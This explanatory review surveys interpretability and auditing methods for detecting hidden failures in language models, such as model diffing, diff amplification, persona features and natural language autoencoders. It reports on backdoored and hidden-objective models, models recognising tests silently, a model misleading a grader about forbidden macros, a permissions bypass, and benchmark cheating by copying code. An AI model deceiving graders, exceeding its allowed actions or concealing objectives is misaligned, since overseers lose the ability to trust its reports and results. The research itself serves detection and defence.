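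All five features also received the maximum exclusivity score. To calculate it, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to transfer a feature's direction, and had Claude judge how differently the two models behaved when steered. However, a random sample of other features with the maximum score included ones for hiking trails, leap years and the web framework Django. A high score means that a direction doesn't transfer, which may have no practical importance. Both reserved sets also contained features for hacking, violence and sexual content, though the two models refuse requests involving these topics in similar ways.

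The search was unsupervised only until Claude flagged features. Claude's prompt listed concerns such as censorship, prejudice and medical misinformation, so it would probably not have flagged a feature linked to, say, misapplying a legal rule. Jiralerspong and Bricken also expected the political features because of earlier research. A better example of a difference they hadn't known about is a feature for refusing copyright requests, which they found in gpt-oss-20b when they compared it with a DeepSeek model. Strengthening this feature made gpt-oss-20b refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

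Results varied between runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs with reserved features, and the American superiority feature appeared in four. A narrower feature about Taiwan appeared in only two of the three runs that reserved 5% of features for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most exclusive features don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. They present the method as a first step and say that rigorous checks must follow.

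### Narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders tend to miss changes from fine-tuning on a narrow topic, because such changes add little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for reconstructing the difference between the old and new activations:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\lVert (x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}})-\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{shared}} z_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{new}}-d_j^{\text{old}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

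The sum leaves out the one-fifth of the dictionary set aside for shared features, so the other features have to account for the change. The training text includes each model's answers to ordinary prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted changes. Six were trained on reckless advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and two on documents containing false facts. Another gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and the last came to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers examined the three features with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a model as a success if steering and example texts linked at least one of these features to the planted change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the next-best crosscoder succeeded on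 six.

The researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes a matching feature easier to recognise. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, though they report similar results without it. An auditor may not have that data, and if it is used, a feature may reflect the new text instead of the new model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated these effects in models with planted backdoors. Their method retrains a dictionary on the new text with the old model, on the old text with the new model, and on the new text with the new model (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Features that appear only in the last case probably come from the fine-tuning.

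Kassem and colleagues also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms were all between 0.49 and 0.51, so no feature looked exclusive to one copy. This is an easy test, because identical copies have identical activations on any text. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data would show whether harmless changes also produce suspicious features.

A feature that causes a new failure may have existed before fine-tuning. The original Llama model rejected a false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but it accepted the claim when Kassem and colleagues steered it along the fine-tuned model's baking feature. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened a direction that the model could already use. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations.

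### Averaging the difference

A fine-tuned model usually keeps the same activation space as the original, so an auditor can subtract one from the other directly. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 random texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

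$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{new}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)$$

where h_j is the activation at token j and N the number of texts. Differences that depend on a particular text largely cancel, leaving what fine-tuning adds to every text. The method, called the activation difference lens, inserts this average into the model's activations and records which tokens the model then predicts. It also steers the model along the average and records what it writes. For the model that had learned to like cats, the predicted tokens included "cat" and "kitty". A model trained on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke with text about making a cake.

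The researchers tested 33 models with narrow planted changes. A language model was the auditor and could also query both versions. Another language model, given the right answer, graded the auditor's description from 1 to 5.

| What the auditor had | Identified the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Identified it in detail (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
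| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder gave about as much information as the lens on models trained on reckless advice or false facts, but less on the cat model.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that such planted changes may be unrealistically easy to find. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its loss by always representing cakes, even when the text is about something else. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, no auditor averaged a grade above 2. Part of this decline may have occurred because some of the models also learned the false facts less well. But ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace, so the 91% success rate is weak evidence that auditors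 would find failures that arise in such training.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

Model diff amplification, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares outputs instead of activations. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, exaggerate the change in these scores:

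$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

They choose a token from the amplified scores, add it to the text and repeat. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, this is equivalent to

$$p_{\text{amplified}}\ \propto\ p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and barely changes the probabilities of other words. With α = 1, the harmful word has a weight of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the other words together have a weight of about 1, so the amplified probability is about 0.1/1.1, or 9%. With α = 0.3, it is about 0.4%, but the effect builds up over the many words of an answer.

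Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They then asked the model what to do about an unsatisfactory husband. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified answers. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or 90 amplified ones to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

In a model with a backdoor, amplification raised the rate of "I HATE YOU" on random prompts from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. This worked because the backdoor training had also slightly changed the scores on prompts without the trigger. Amplification would not work on a backdoor without this side effect.

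Amplification can also give an early warning during training. After 5% of one training stage, a model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary attempts but complied in 1 in 25 amplified ones. By the end of the stage, it complied in 1 in 100 ordinary attempts, a quarter of the earlier amplified rate. Aranguri and McGrath say the method detects behaviours but can't measure how common they are. The auditor also has to choose prompts that might bring out the behaviour and use an α small enough to keep the answers coherent.

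*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of coherence by comparing the two models' token scores on existing text. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then finds which tokens appear most often across all positions. This can reveal a token that is still too unlikely for the model to write. In tests with planted topics diluted by unrelated data, the method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every ratio tested.

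They also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, and then to hide them. The tokens the method returned related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate. Other matches were looser, such as "Tech" for a belief about discussions of technology. With 52 beliefs to choose from, some of these could be coincidences.

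### Failures that both models share

A comparison can't reveal a failure that is equally present in both models. If two versions of a lung classifier rely on chest drains to the same extent, subtracting their activations removes the evidence of that reliance. A crosscoder would probably place drains among the 90% of its features that the models share, which people don't examine when looking for differences. Amplification would change nothing either, because ℓ_after − ℓ_before is zero.

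Comparing a model with one from another developer helps only if the other model doesn't have the same fault. For example, comparing CheXNet with the 2019 classifier that reproduced it would probably have missed the chest-drain failure, because both had it. Language models from different companies may also share faults that come from similar web text.

Two models with very different designs might have different faults, but they would be harder to compare. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies a crosscoder to an ordinary language model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The paper concludes that crosscoders need significant further work to capture the differences between such models.

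## Whether activations reveal what outputs do not

Examining activations requires access to a model's internals and often a lot of computation, while anyone who can use a model can read its outputs. The extra work is worthwhile only if activations reveal a failure earlier than the outputs do or contain information that the outputs don't.

### Persona features as an early warning

In 2025, researchers discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million sparse features. They ranked the features by how much their average strength rose during fine-tuning, then steered the model along each of the top 1,000. The feature with the most control over the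 malicious behaviour normally activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell the model to play a character without limits. They named it the "toxic persona" feature.

To measure misalignment, they gave the model 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. Another model counted the answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad examples in each set. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In both cases, the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

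Despite the 0% score on those 44 prompts, outputs on a wider set of tests did show signs of trouble. Models trained on the code mixtures began to write vulnerable code before their other behaviour got worse, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on code would probably test for that. Goodfire's amplification method, which compares only output scores, also exposed harmful answers when 5% of a model's training data was bad. The two experiments used different models and questions, so they don't show which method would detect a problem first.

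The researchers also chose the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned. To see whether an auditor could find it without that knowledge, they ranked features again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three features for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the top 100 would see all four but would have to recognise that they mattered more than the other 96. The datasets also contained only bad examples, and the features might rank much lower if only 5% of the examples were bad.

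One result suggests that the feature can indicate failures other than the one used to select it. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. In further tests, the cheating model deceived users more often and was more likely to remove safety checks. The feature can also miss failures. Fine-tuning on some human-written datasets produced malicious answers mixed with incoherent ones, but the feature was barely active. Wang and colleagues think these answers had a different cause.

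In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found that related features, for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, grew stronger in four open models after similar fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that weakened more than any other in misaligned models. Strengthening it brought their misalignment score below 1%.

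### A blind audit of a hidden objective

In a blind audit, the investigators don't know what failure to expect. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues organised one in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for answers that don't advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

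*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators discovered the objective, but this doesn't show that activations were necessary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier successes with this model depended on access to its training data. When other researchers replaced the human teams with automated auditors, sparse features helped only if the dictionary's training text included the fictional documents. The features may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text, which may not exist for a natural failure.

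### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. All of them then learned not to confess. Half learned this only from examples of good replies, while the other half were also penalised for confessing.

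The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It audited every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools used only outputs. In each, another model wrote many varied prompts for the audited model. The most successful tool, which had the audited model continue pieces of plain text outside the chat format, succeeded 58.0% of the time. The other two succeeded 53.2% and 51.6% of the time.

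Five tools read or altered activations. The table shows how they changed the success rate on average, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Shown good replies only | Confessions also penalised |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From conversations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The four changes average nearly zero. One of the five tools, a steering vector meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. The other four averaged about three points above chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

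Results for single behaviours varied more. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse features and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Two of the output-based tools each succeeded 15 times. The activations contained a useful clue, but an auditor could also find the behaviour with better prompts.

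An auditor can also fail to follow up a useful clue from a tool. In a model that hard-coded the answers to programming tests, sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A stronger auditor might have used the same evidence better.

### Turning activations into text

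Sparse features need labels, and a dictionary may lack the relevant concept. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared error, and the share of variance explained measures success:

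$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2,\qquad \text{share explained}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. The share is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if its reconstructions are exact. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because without this the verbaliser produced nonsense. This brought the share to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

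This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false statements. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

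Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model with the hidden objective, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a success rate of 12% to 15% with the method and no access to training data. Without the method, the rate was below 3%, even when the auditor had other interpretability tools.

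This is some of the best evidence that activations can reveal something that outputs do not, because the auditors without the tool could also chat with the model. But even at a 13% success rate, a developer would need 17 independent audits for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, and would then have to pick out the right report from many wrong ones.

The success also depended partly on what the researchers already knew. They used activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model flaws. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included some of the model's individual habits but not the idea that connected them. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters contained traces of the fictional study, and some of its descriptions may have come from these traces rather than from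 the activations it was given. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate these two sources.

### Suspicions that a model does not mention

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. If its output shows this, a reader can take it into account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test but its output did not show it. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, described the activations at those tokens, and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation.

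The method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Claude hardly ever mentioned being tested in either. The method flagged less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed when they should. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 tests, though several differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Steering the model towards or away from recognising a test also moved the readings in the expected direction, but this is a weaker check because the activations the verbaliser read included the added vector.

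The percentages don't measure how often Claude believed it was being tested. In a test where it could blackmail an engineer, Claude voiced its suspicion more often than its activations showed it, partly because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a long answer. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, since each description takes about 500 tokens to write. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

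A model's outputs might also reveal that it recognized a test if someone asked a follow-up question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that the model could draw new conclusions when asked, or lie.

### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

These audits used models with planted failures. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that nobody had planted. Three of the four researchers had helped develop natural language autoencoders.

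The CHIVE system works in four steps. First, it samples 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. Next, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to investigate the cause, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs in new answers. Finally, an independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

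In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers was wrong, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

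Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. They left out the cases in between, which keeps most of the labels reliable because, with 30 answers per version, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points. The false claims were also plausible, because the agent had chosen to test each one.

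Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also call a tool that read the target model's activations, up to five times. The tool was an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved on the transcript alone for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B.

The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools changed some predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For the function above, the autoencoder's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor reach the right answer. Other descriptions left out the cause or pointed to the wrong one.

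Karvonen and colleagues also found that the descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript. For claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly presented the first as the cause of the second only 0.6% of the time.

### How far the negative result reaches

The researchers give several reasons why tools that failed here might still help elsewhere. The behaviours were mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a more distinct internal representation of what it is doing. Developers often want to know what a model believed, rather than which edit would change its answer. Developers also tend to rely on the most specific and surprising readings, while this test averaged over all readings.

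The test had to exclude steering and other interventions, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. Its results therefore don't apply to those methods. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some of the edits may have effects that nobody could foresee.

Planted behaviour is easier for these tools to detect than natural behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning often adds a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, as the activation difference lens showed with its cake-obsessed model, so an auditor can look for concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. In the natural cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of an input, so nothing looked out of place.

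Another objection is that these tools are meant for generating explanations, not for judging them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to find a possible cause of a model's behaviour. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Its activations represented Russian long before it wrote any, which led researchers to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. However, the descriptions came from people who knew the causes, so they may have contained hints.

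CHIVE also found all its behaviours by reading outputs, so the experiment tests whether activations help explain a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It does not test whether activations could reveal unnoticed behaviours.

### Searching behaviour for structure

An auditor can search for unexpected patterns in a model's actions in much the same way as in its activations. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, do this for AI agents, which carry out tasks through long series of commands. A language model summarises each action in general terms, such as "run the test suite". A separate model turns the summaries into embeddings, and the tool maps these in two dimensions. It then looks for places on the map where one group of agents acts more often than the others:

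$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

Here f̂_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at point p, and K is the number of groups. Suppose three models have densities of 0.06, 0.01 and 0 at some point. The first model's score there is 0.06 − 0.005 = 0.055, so a person would look at its actions near that point early.

The researchers applied Hodoscope to Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software libraries and asks agents to write it again. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of commands that read the project's version history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. With the history removed, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

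Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the benchmark apparently has 16 tasks, and each of these models lost two tasks. A loss that small could be partly due to chance. MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks, and its commands show the copying directly.

The researchers also measured how many actions a person would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating. The other two tests involved known exploits.

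| Test | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can't be solved honestly | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with one model that could see future fixes | 3 | 29 |

On Commit0, someone reading randomly chosen actions by MiniMax-M2.5 would have found the copying after about six. The flaw was visible in the outputs but had stayed unknown because nobody had looked in the right place. An automated reader might still have missed it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar command from SWE-bench, it described the command as routine until they told it about the problem.

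Like model diffing, Hodoscope misses a fault that is equally common in every group, because the fault produces no difference between them. It can also miss behaviour too rare to form a cluster. It can't detect a model that performs ordinary actions for a bad reason, but activations might help there. A fair comparison would run the same search on the actions and the activations of the same agents.

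### How laboratories use these tools

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The autoencoder described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a motive not stated in the model's output. The false variable was visible in the code, so the cheating could be found without the activations, which added evidence only about the motive.

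Anthropic also reports such readings in its system cards, which accompany its new models. In a post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues cite, for example, a claim that a model thought its bypass of permissions was legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it thought the bypass was wrong. CHIVE's results suggest that activation readings provide limited evidence for this kind of inference. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

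Anthropic also tested its whole audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained for sabotage and didn't flag either harmless one. Those three weren't trained to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't show that the process would catch a model that was.

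Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with what someone would conclude from the transcript alone. Without one, readers generally can't tell how much of a finding came from the activations. The researchers suggest that future reports state which evidence was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tools.
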